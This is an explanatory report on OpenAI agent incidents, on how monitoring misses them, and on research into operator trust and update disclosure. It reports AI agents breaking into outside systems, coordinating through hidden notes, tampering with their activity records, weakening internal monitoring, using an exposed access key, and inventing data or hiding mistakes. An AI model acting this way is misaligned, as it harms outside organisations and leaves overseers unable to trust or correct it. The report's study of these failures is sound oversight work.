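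The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster once it had detected a problem. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour. That hour is counted from detection, so the agents may have been active for longer. The institute's staff also had an advantage, because OpenAI had said publicly a week earlier what such activity could lead to.

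### Why warning signs are hard to recognise

OpenAI runs so many agents that people cannot read everything they do. Its records of past activity come to about 50 petabytes, which would take one person 66 million years to read, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

Automatic checks reduce the work, but when a behaviour is rare, most of the runs they flag may be false alarms. Suppose a developer has records of a billion runs, and an agent broke into an outside system in 100 of them. A check that caught all 100 but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless runs would flag about 100,100 runs, of which only about one in a thousand would be a break-in. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. A check that required stronger evidence would raise fewer false alarms but would probably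 miss some of the break-ins.

Many incidents also consist of steps that look harmless individually. On 12 May one of OpenAI's agents left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. The note would hardly have worried anyone who found it, but about 700 agents eventually took part in the Hugging Face attack. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring systems tend to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination that is visible only across the whole group. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about an unreleased model that it temporarily withdrew from internal use. In a statement reproduced by the AI newsletter thezvi, the company said that each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome of the whole sequence.

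This does not fully explain the delay over Hugging Face, because some of the warnings looked serious on their own, such as forbidden internet access in May and administrator-level control of a shared service in July. People noticed both, but they had no single place where someone would have seen the May observation, the June alarm and the July failure together.

Monitoring also requires defined limits on what an agent may do. Arora notes that many organisations deploy agents without specifying these limits, so the monitors compare behaviour with "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'". The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, and government websites were a sensible place to look for the data. OpenAI says its agents also took information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, but that it found no unauthorised access there. In some other cases,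 the company could not tell whether an organisation had meant the information to be public.

Some of these cases would be easier to detect with a more precise rule, such as Arora's suggestion that monitoring treat it as a warning sign when an agent looks for another way in after being refused access. The Medicare agent had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency when it turned to the portal. The rule would also flag many agents that merely try a second search engine, unless it distinguished a page that fails to load from one that refuses access.

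### A research finding or a security incident?

When staff do recognise that an agent has misbehaved, their response depends on how they classify the behaviour. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed its role one day after making the connection. It handled the wiki posts as research, and saw them as another example of behaviour it had already described in its notes on GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", which it would normally discuss in publications such as system cards.

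According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, this distinction is real, since the posts did not clearly fit the categories in the European code of practice that OpenAI had signed. But a system card may appear months after the event, and its readers want to know about a model in general. The wiki's moderator needed to know in June who was filling the site with posts and how to stop them.

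The classification may also have kept useful information from OpenAI's own security staff. The visits to the wiki came six days before the alarm about the internal message board. In both places, agents left notes for one another and shared ways around their restrictions. A responder who knew about both would have had stronger grounds for stopping the hacking test, because the behaviour would have begun to look like a pattern. OpenAI has since published a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment that do not fit its usual security process.

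Some of the delay may have been deliberate. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership learned of the wiki posts weeks before the researchers published, and kept quiet while dealing with Hugging Face. Two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was locked down and shaped by company lawyers. Reuters had previously reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. Better monitoring would not fix this kind of delay, because the delay begins after someone at the company already knows.

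### The search through old records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its records for others. It is working back month by month, as far as November 2025, and using AI to help sift them. The News International reports that the search covers unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords, and the use of sensitive credentials. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI expects it to take months. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

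One person briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI says it prefers to send a notice whenever an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the agent may only have read public information, so the number of notices is not a count of break-ins. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that Hugging Face remains the most severe case the company has identified.

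The search will probably miss some things. Arora says that about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. A search also finds only the kinds of behaviour that investigators have thought to look for, although they can repeat it as they learn more.

Outsiders have found many of the incidents, sometimes months after they happened. In September the research firm Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to several attempts to get into government websites. Volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used as meeting places, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These researchers had only public traces, while OpenAI had the agents' full records. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and some agents on the wiki were easy to spot because they used names such as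 "OpenAIResearcher".

### Monitoring agents while they work

OpenAI was already extensively monitoring some of its agents before the first wiki post. In March 2026 it said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its staff used. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, reviewed each agent's actions and written reasoning after the agent had acted, and people received the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

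IT Brief Australia reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Many of these came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. By the rule of three, zero cases in 10 million trajectories would put the rate below about one in 3 million, but only for behaviour the monitor can recognise.

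It is hard to judge from the published results how much the monitor can detect. Encouragingly, it flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, and others that they had not. But employees report only what they notice, and the most worrying behaviour would be missed by both people and the monitor. The 0.1% of trajectories that the monitor does not cover may also matter. There could be 10,000 of them in every 10 million, mostly from unusual or local setups, where a baseline from the other 99.9% may not apply.

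None of this protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from agents in a hacking test, where OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later ran the automatic review from its products on a sample of records from the attack, and the review flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company thus had a tool that could have alerted it, but was not using it where its agents were most likely to do damage. OpenAI has since promised to use much more computing power to monitor its research models.

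Speed is the other limitation. A review within 30 minutes is fast enough to investigate a suspicious code change, but an agent can delete a disk or publish a file in far less time. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay until the monitor can check actions before agents carry them out. In October 2026, according to Reuters, the company also disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks.

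### Finding failures from users' reactions

Monitors need some description of what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to find failures that nobody has listed in advance. AI models review past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something that could explain the change, and group similar cases.

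A user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should clear some cells or remove entire rows. ChatGPT chose entire rows and didn't suggest a backup. Its answer could have seemed reasonable until the user reported that all the data had gone. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do. Williams and colleagues later measured how often that second failure occurs, but someone has to know that a failure exists before anyone can measure it.

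Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Checking only these conversations makes the search more efficient but misses many violations. Suppose the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 10% of those contain a violation, compared with 5% of the rest. The judges could find the 100 violations in the conversations they examined, but would miss the 450 in the other 9,000.

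Sheahan tested whether the method could find differences between models that OpenAI already knew about. Without being told what to expect, the judges found that GPT-5 had more tone problems than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public complaints and release notes. More capable judges also did better on a test set with known answers. These checks show that the judges can detect real patterns, but they don't measure how many unknown failures the judges miss.

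The method also depends on a user being unhappy with the result. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped somebody write messages asking another person for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The possible victim was not part of the conversation, and the judges caught the case only because the messages themselves sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls fortunate. Agents in training or tests often have no user, and the people they affect, such as the wiki's moderator, complain in places the judges never check.

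## How does this ignorance affect trust and oversight, and does more information help?

Operators cannot wait for a provider to search its records before they decide how closely to check a system's work. A doctor has to accept a recommendation or go through the scan again, and a programmer has to read an agent's code or only run the tests. Calibrated trust means checking as much as the system's reliability calls for. Researchers who study people and machines call it *misuse* when someone accepts wrong advice and *disuse* when someone rejects correct advice. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See add that well-placed trust also differs between parts of a system and changes when the system's abilities change.

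Suppose checking an answer takes 2 minutes and fixing an uncaught error takes 200. Checking then saves time only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. Operators who don't know the error rate, or who know only last month's, can't tell whether checking saves time.

### Relying on a system that has changed

Suppose the system used to be wrong in 0.5% of cases, and an operator sensibly checked only one answer in ten. An unannounced update then raises the error rate to 3%. Each unchecked answer now leads to an average of 6 minutes of later repairs, three times as long as checking it would take, but the operator has no reason to change a habit that has worked well.

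If errors come to light only through checks, the operator will find one about every 333 tasks, after accepting about nine other wrong answers. At 300 tasks a month, the first discovery takes more than a month on average, and the registrar in the stroke case had only four days. A single discovery doesn't prove much, because even the old version made mistakes. This is one way oversight can come late without anyone being careless.

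The operator can also be blamed. A reviewer who doesn't know about the update will see only that the operator accepted a wrong answer they could have checked. Without a record of the change, the reviewer can't tell that checking one answer in ten was a good policy until the update. People who expect this kind of review have less reason to report the next strange result, especially if they suspect, as many sub-postmasters did, that they caused it themselves.

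### Abandoning a sound system

A single odd event can lead to the opposite mistake. In the earlier example, a site that saw its first fault on task 301 could not tell whether the true rate was nearer 1 in 12,000 or 1 in 54. At 1 in 54, leaving an answer unchecked loses an average of 3.7 minutes, so the operator should check everything. At 1 in 12,000, the average loss is one second, and checking everything would waste ten hours a month.

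People seem to become distrustful after they see a machine fail. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. People find errors less alarming when they know the reason for them, but they still don't know how often the errors happen.

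People who stop using a system also stop collecting evidence about it, which makes their decision hard to correct. A crew that switches off an alert after one strange alarm will miss the occasions when the alert is right. This also weakens oversight, because the crew may never report the strange alarm once the problem seems to have gone away. A crew that wrongly assumes the alarm is normal won't report it either, so the provider can miss the event in both cases.

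### The automation conundrum

In 2017 Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people supervise machines, described a more general difficulty that she calls the *automation conundrum*. The more automation designers add to a system, and the more reliable they make it, the less likely its operators are to notice a problem and take over successfully. People have little reason to watch a reliable system closely, and they get little practice in doing its work themselves.

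A system that rarely fails also gives its crew little chance to learn how it fails. At 300 tasks a month, a crew would see 15 failures a month if the system failed once in 20 tasks, but only one in almost three years if it failed once in 10,000.

Improving a system can still make it safer, even if the crew then misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose an improvement cuts errors from 50 to 5 in every 10,000 tasks, while the share that the crew misses rises from 10% to 60%. The number of missed errors falls from 5 to 3. But if the improvement had cut errors only to 10, the number missed would have risen to 6. A provider that measures only its model's accuracy can't tell whether the number of missed errors has fallen or risen.

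Operators learn little about rare failures from experience, so the obvious remedy is to tell them what they can't observe. Experiments with several kinds of information have had mixed results.

### Learning where a system makes mistakes

People who work with an AI system for a while form a *mental model* of it, including some idea of when it goes wrong. Bansal and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that the kind of errors a system makes matters as well as the number. People can learn to work around errors more easily if the errors follow a simple rule and the system makes them consistently.

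An update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time at first. For each object, they could accept Marvin's advice or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but at a cost. They did best if they learned which objects Marvin got wrong and computed only those. When an update made Marvin more accurate but moved its mistakes to different objects, the teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had not been updated, because the workers had to learn the pattern again. Updates that didn't introduce new kinds of mistakes improved the teams' results.

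Researchers measure this property of an update as its *compatibility*:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

The table gives an invented example with 100 cases. The crew has learned to check the 20 cases that the old version gets wrong, and accepts the other 80.

| | Old version | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
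| AI errors | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in cases the old version got right | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Compatibility | – | 90% | 100% |
| Errors the crew misses | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Both updates halve the AI's errors. But with the incompatible one, the crew spends its effort on 20 cases, 18 of which the AI now gets right, and lets through eight errors in cases where it has learned to trust the AI. Those eight are the 10% of previously correct cases that the update gets wrong, though a developer might find 90% compatibility reassuring.

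This happens without anyone intending it. In simulated updates for three high-stakes uses, training on more data improved accuracy, but compatibility could be surprisingly low. Sheng and Lu found the same pattern in small language models, where each more accurate version failed programming tasks that its predecessor had solved.

Developers can reduce the problem during training by adding a penalty for mistakes that the old version did not make. A higher penalty makes the update more compatible with the old version but usually less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes tailoring the penalty to each user to improve this trade-off. Among six groups of users, the best tailored version improved it by about 4% for two groups and by about 60% for another. Tailoring requires the developer to know which cases each user handles, and the developer won't know this for many hospitals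 and software companies.

In the Marvin experiment, a note listing the objects Marvin now got wrong might have saved the workers much of the relearning. The reported comparison doesn't test this, because it covers kinds of update and not ways of announcing them.

### Reliability figures

A 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, summarised in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), suggests that telling operators how often a system is right overall is not enough. Pilots had to decide what to do about ice forming in flight, with advice from an automated aid. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its current confidence, which changed from case to case. The pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

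An overall figure can still influence how people use other information. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment, participants learned how reliable an automated aid was before each block of tasks. When they knew that reliability was low, they rejected good advice too often. Showing them the aid's reasoning reduced this error and also helped them reject bad advice. When they knew that reliability was high, the same display did not stop them from accepting bad advice. The experimenters suspected that participants had not examined the display closely enough, as the automation conundrum would predict.

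This is mildly encouraging for a crew whose system has just changed. A warning that reliability has fallen might lead them to look harder at information already on the screen, though a reassuring figure from the previous version could make them less attentive to it.

### Confidence, case by case

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports a new experiment on whether people benefit from knowing how sure an aid is about each piece of advice. In the experiment, 131 students in Australia each completed 200 missions. On every mission they chose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The aid, an automated Recommender, suggested one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions.

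For about half the students, the Recommender's output also included a confidence label, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters explained in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Both labels were accurate, and they appeared equally often.

The students who saw the labels were neither more accurate nor faster overall than those who did not, and they reported about the same workload and trust. They did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice and took longer to decide, which roughly cancelled out the benefit.

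The accuracy of the two aids helps explain why the students' results differed from the pilots'. The pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting all of its low-confidence advice would have avoided three mistakes for every correct answer lost. The Recommender was right 60% of the time even when it was less confident, so rejecting all of that advice would have been wrong more often than right. The students could have benefited from treating the label as a signal to check more carefully. They did slow down, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad.

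Other results are also mixed. According to the same review of earlier work, people responded better to alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", than to alarms that were simply on or off. But people who judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots gained nothing from seeing an aid's confidence, whether as a score, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the alarm studies were also doing a second task. With less time to check for themselves, they may have depended more on the aid's signal.

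*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments with more than 1,500 participants and AI systems about as accurate as the people they advised. People and AI together did better than either did alone, but none of the explanations tested made the teams significantly more accurate than just showing the AI's confidence. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but in those the AI alone did better than the person or the best team, so people could have improved merely by agreeing with it more often.

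A base rate has some of the same limitations as a confidence label. Learning that a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 tasks may change how willing an operator is to keep using the system, but the operator still can't tell from that rate whether a particular answer is one of the bad ones.

### Showing the reasoning

In the 2024 experiment with the Recommender, every student also completed half the missions with a fuller display. It showed which vehicle the Recommender considered better on each measure and which conditions, such as rain, it had included in its calculations. The extra information helped the students distinguish good advice from bad and decide faster. They also felt less workload and trusted the Recommender more.

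Almost all the gain in accuracy came from students accepting correct advice more often, as they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six of their group's experiments with this task. The fuller display also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a separate meta-analysis in which greater transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on it. Two decades earlier, Dzindolet and colleagues had found that explaining an aid's errors increased unwarranted reliance on it.

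Such displays may therefore help a crew that is about to abandon a sound system more than a crew that still trusts a system that has changed. This may be partly because of how the errors appeared. If the Recommender overlooked a patch of rain, its chart lacked the rain symbol, so a student had to notice that something was missing, which may be harder than spotting a wrong number.

The finding on wrong advice is also less certain than the finding on correct advice, because it is based on fewer missions. In each of the two new experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues report, a participant received wrong advice on only about 10 of the 50 missions with each display, and correct advice on about 40. Pooling the experiments helps, but they all come from one research group and use nearly the same task.

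In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether people examine such information more carefully when the system makes no recommendation. They divided 142 students into groups that saw no extra information, some, or a lot. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with the system's recommendations and 85% without, so on average they did slightly better than the system even without its advice. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. But the difference between the information's effects with and without a recommendation was not statistically significant, and may be due to chance.

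After each mission, the students who had extra information also had to say whether it had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time when they had received no recommendation and 93% when they had, which suggests that a recommendation makes people look slightly less carefully. Someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time, so people can apparently find many of the errors when asked to look. However, the experiment had no comparison group that saw the information without being asked to judge it.

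Another idea is to let operators choose when to see an explanation, because people may pay more attention to information they have requested. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students and then, after simplifying the task, with another 88. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. Students could ask for the fuller display whenever they liked, with almost no downside.

When students could choose whether to see the fuller display, they asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a sixth of the students in the first experiment and a quarter in the second never asked for it. Having the choice did not make students better at telling good advice from bad than always or never having the fuller display.

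The students asked for an explanation more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This habit would be a weak protection after an update, because a changed system can fail on tasks that look easy, and operators would be least likely to ask about those tasks.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

Students at a quiet desk have more time to read a display than most crews. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a test of 24 army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In ten-minute sessions on a computer, the aviators had to keep a moving circle on target, watch warning lights, answer radio calls and manage fuel at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks and score about 80% to 85% on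 it.

In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the system's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which it would step in. In the other half, pilots saw only the switches. The experimenters also varied who controlled the handovers. In some sessions the system suggested handing over a task and the pilot decided, while in others the system took tasks over and gave them back on its own.

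Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and did not increase trust, and they recommend leaving it off by default in demanding phases of flight. Their evidence for increased workload is weaker than this advice suggests. The pilots' own workload ratings averaged about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. The averages also appear to favour the panel on several measures that the researchers count as evidence against it. Pilots with the panel scored higher on multitasking, on monitoring the lights and on predicting what would happen next. They also scored slightly higher on questions about the current state of the system, though that difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on questions about the broader situation, such as which tasks the automation had handled in the previous round. The main analysis combined ten measures into one, and the stated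 direction of its result is hard to reconcile with these averages.

The case for letting pilots decide is somewhat stronger. They averaged 82% to 85% on questions about the broader situation when they controlled the handovers, compared with 57% to 70% when the system did. But they did worse on questions about the system's current state, scoring 51% to 60% when in control against 62% to 66% when not. Pilots in control also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but it could just as well be overconfidence, since the automation performs at about 80%.

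The panel showed the pilot's workload and the system's rules for stepping in, not how often the automation failed. Whatever effect it had is therefore weak evidence about the effects of base rates or update warnings. A one-line notice before a flight would also place different demands on a pilot than a graph that keeps moving during it.

### When errors are common and steady

In the 2024 and 2025 experiments with uncrewed vehicles, the aid was wrong often, and its error rate stayed constant throughout. A student who completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time saw 50 errors in about two hours, and learned after each mission whether the advice had been correct. People in those conditions can work out a system's reliability for themselves. The 2023 experiment varied the aid's reliability, but the experimenters told participants about it before each block. A hospital crew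 may see one error in a year and never learn about another. Telling the crew members the error rate could therefore be much more useful than these results imply, or it could have no effect because nothing in their experience makes the number seem real to them.

Most of the participants were also students who risked at most a smaller bonus. Experts could behave differently, but studies of ship navigation and nuclear plant control have generally found that transparency improves experts' performance too. Those studies, like the ones with students, mostly concern the reasoning behind a system's advice.

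Rare failures are hard to study in experiments. If an aid failed once in 10,000 missions and each participant completed 200, experimenters would need 50 participants to see one failure on average, and nearly all of them would see nothing unusual. Experimenters could instead plant the same odd event in every session and vary what they say about it. One group would hear nothing, another would hear that the maker knows of the behaviour and sees it once in 10,000 tasks, and a third would hear that it first appeared after last week's update. The experimenters could then record who kept using the aid, who checked more and who reported the event.

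They would also need to plant a second event later in the session. A notice that a behaviour is rare and already known might stop people from abandoning a sound system after the first event, but it might also lead them to dismiss the second, which could be their best evidence that the rate has changed.

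## What should operators be told, when and in what form?

Providers have to decide what to tell operators before anyone has run such an experiment. An important change can get lost among dozens of trivial ones if they announce everything, but if they announce nothing, operators go on trusting what they learned from an older version. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers announce only the changes that could affect how people should rely on the system, and offer a rule for identifying them.

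### A threshold for announcing updates

A high-risk medical system has approval to operate within certain limits. If an update takes it outside those limits, Ferrario and Hatherley want a new assessment or a return to the old version. Their rule applies to updates that stay within the limits, such as the retraining of the stroke software.

The provider first lists the properties that matter for the system's use, such as its accuracy or its performance for particular groups of patients, and decides how to measure each one. Ferrario and Hatherley call this the *trustworthiness profile*. Measuring these properties at time t gives a set of numbers, m(t), and a *level function* assigns each possible set to one of a few levels. In their simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the level changes at 0.68 and 0.90. A fall from 0.96 to 0.92 leaves the system on the top level, but a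 fall from 0.91 to 0.89 moves it down a level, and somebody has to act. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a sliding scale so that small fluctuations don't keep prompting reassessments, although a system with accuracy hovering around 0.90 would still keep changing level.

The stroke software stayed on the top level throughout, so the levels alone would not have produced a warning. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore add a rule for changes within a level:

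if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update

Here t₀ is the deployment date and tᵢ is the date of a later update. Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements, in the simplest version the sum of the absolute differences. The threshold ε has to be small enough for the rule to apply before the system reaches the edge of its level. The provider can also weight the measurements, for example to count deteriorations more than improvements.

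Comparing each update with the original deployment catches slow drift. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and every update lowers accuracy by 1 point. No update exceeds ε when compared with the one before it, but the sixth brings the total drop to 6 points and triggers a notice.

However, measuring from a fixed starting point can miss a large change. Suppose one update crosses the threshold, the hospital announces it, and the staff get used to the new behaviour over the next year. Another update then returns every measurement to its starting value. The distance from t₀ is now zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though the staff face a change as large as the first. Measuring from the last version that the hospital announced would solve this and still catch slow drift.

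The rule also depends heavily on what the provider puts in the profile. In the stroke example, the provider retrained the model after new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changed its input data. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but the software began to recommend transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. A profile containing only overall accuracy would probably not have triggered a notice. Ferrario and Hatherley say that the right measures and thresholds vary from case to case, and ask that the reasons for choosing them be recorded.

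They suggest a banner on the triage screen with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping it would show which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers would get a longer summary and auditors the full record. But a registrar with minutes to decide may not tap, and wouldn't know from the warning alone whether to be more suspicious of advice to transfer a patient or advice to wait. The banner itself should show whether the software now recommends transfer more or less often. It should also mention any sizeable group whose recommendations changed in the opposite direction, because a net rise in transfers could hide patients who should be transferred but whom the software now recommends watching.

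Ferrario and Hatherley also want the deployer to acknowledge each notice, so that a later review can establish who knew about the change. Any decision by the provider that an update was too small to announce would also be on record. These records would help close the gap in responsibility in the stroke case. But a hospital could treat a tap on a banner at three in the morning as proof that the registrar understood the notice, and blame the registrar, who had the least time to read it.

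### Three triggers for providers

Abraham and Bucknall's proposal is aimed at companies that serve models over the internet. It replaces vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
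| Drift | Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, available tools, computing budget or the program that splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A component trigger would have applied to two of the changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026, the lower default for reasoning and the new line limiting the length of answers. Anthropic would not have had to predict whether users would notice. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt is harder to cover. Someone who bypasses a company's review process is unlikely to file a disclosure, so the log would have to record such edits automatically.

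The flattering version of GPT-4o came from a change to the model itself, which shows why the other triggers are also necessary. A broad comparison of replies might have detected the change in tone that OpenAI's own tests missed, though it would not have shown whether users should worry about it.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for the tests. A company could keep its model's answers steady on the reference prompts while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Component triggers are harder to game this way, because the company has either changed the prompt or it hasn't.

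A trigger based on any change to a component applies even when an engineer corrects a spelling mistake, so it suits a public log but not alerts on a hospital ward. A provider could log every change, run its tests, and notify operators only when the results cross a threshold like Ferrario and Hatherley's. Neither proposal settles where the thresholds should be, and Abraham and Bucknall call their own numbers illustrative.

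### A notice for a hospital ward

An invented example shows what a notice might contain. A hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis. Of every 100 patients, 5 have it. An update changes the software's average results as follows:

| Per 100 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 4 | 4.25 |
| Alerts | 10 | 15 |
| False alerts | 6 | 10.75 |
| Share of sepsis cases detected | 80% | 85% |
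| Share of alerts that are correct | 40% | 28% |

The provider can truthfully announce that the software now detects more cases. For the nurses, the main change is that they will see 50% more alerts, and a smaller share of them will be correct. Over 400 patients, the update finds one more case of sepsis and produces 20 more alerts, 19 of them false. If each alert takes ten minutes to deal with, the extra alerts will take more than three hours of nursing time. Finding the extra case may well be worth that time, but the ward needs to plan for it.

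In the example, whether the provider has to announce anything also depends on which measures the profile includes. Suppose ε is 0.10. If the profile contains only the share of cases detected, the distance is 0.05 and the provider doesn't have to announce anything. Adding the share of correct alerts and the number of alerts per patient brings the distance to about 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.22, more than twice the threshold, so the provider has to make an announcement.

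A nurse could read this notice in a few seconds:

> **The sepsis alert changed on 12 May.** Expect about 15 alerts per 100 patients, up from 10. About 28 in 100 alerts are for a patient with sepsis, down from 40. The software still misses about 3 in 20 sepsis cases, down from 4. Keep checking every patient it flags. Report anything odd to the ward's AI contact.

The instruction to keep checking is important because nurses could take alerts less seriously now that a smaller share of them are correct. Over 400 patients, the software now detects 17 cases instead of 16. If nurses acted on every correct alert before the update, dismissing just one of the 17 correct alerts afterwards would cancel the improvement.

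The hospital should use its own figures where it can. On a ward where only 2 in 100 patients have sepsis, about 13% of the updated software's alerts would be correct, even if it were just as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Before the update, the provider could run both versions on the hospital's past cases. The hospital would then have the numbers in time for the first shift, and could ask for a delay if the ward was short of staff.

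### OpenAI's procedure for reporting incidents

A notice like this covers a change the provider made on purpose. Operators also need to know when a model has done something nobody intended. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing such incidents, along with six reports.

Any OpenAI employee can flag behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators consider what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. The procedure doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish every unusual output. The company says it wants to develop more objective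 criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports. It has set no deadline for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify third parties. The attack on Hugging Face would have belonged to this last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents most likely to matter to other organisations may therefore take the longest to reach the public.

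Each report OpenAI publishes describes what happened, any harm it did and how the company discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI can publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which helps operators who could take precautions in the meantime.

Two of the first six reports concern the summaries models write so they can continue long tasks. An unreleased model put instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries, including an instruction to ignore messages from developers. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. In one case, after failing to find some historical data, it proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

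In the third report, a model looking for earnings figures used an access key that someone had left exposed online. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them. Another model already had the right answer to a question about lakes, but uploaded a file to the internet to have a source to cite. The last two reports describe models that used an internal software repository as a message board, and agents that shared a spreadsheet through a public website even though their task allowed only local files.

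OpenAI warned readers not to treat the reports as evidence of how often models misbehave, but one of them includes the kind of figure operators need. Instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour appeared in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored during Sol's training, but only 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The rates may differ in ordinary use, but they give a developer a reason to check Sol's accounts of its own work more carefully. Press accounts of the 27 altered summaries give no total to compare them with, only OpenAI's statement that the behaviour was extremely rare.

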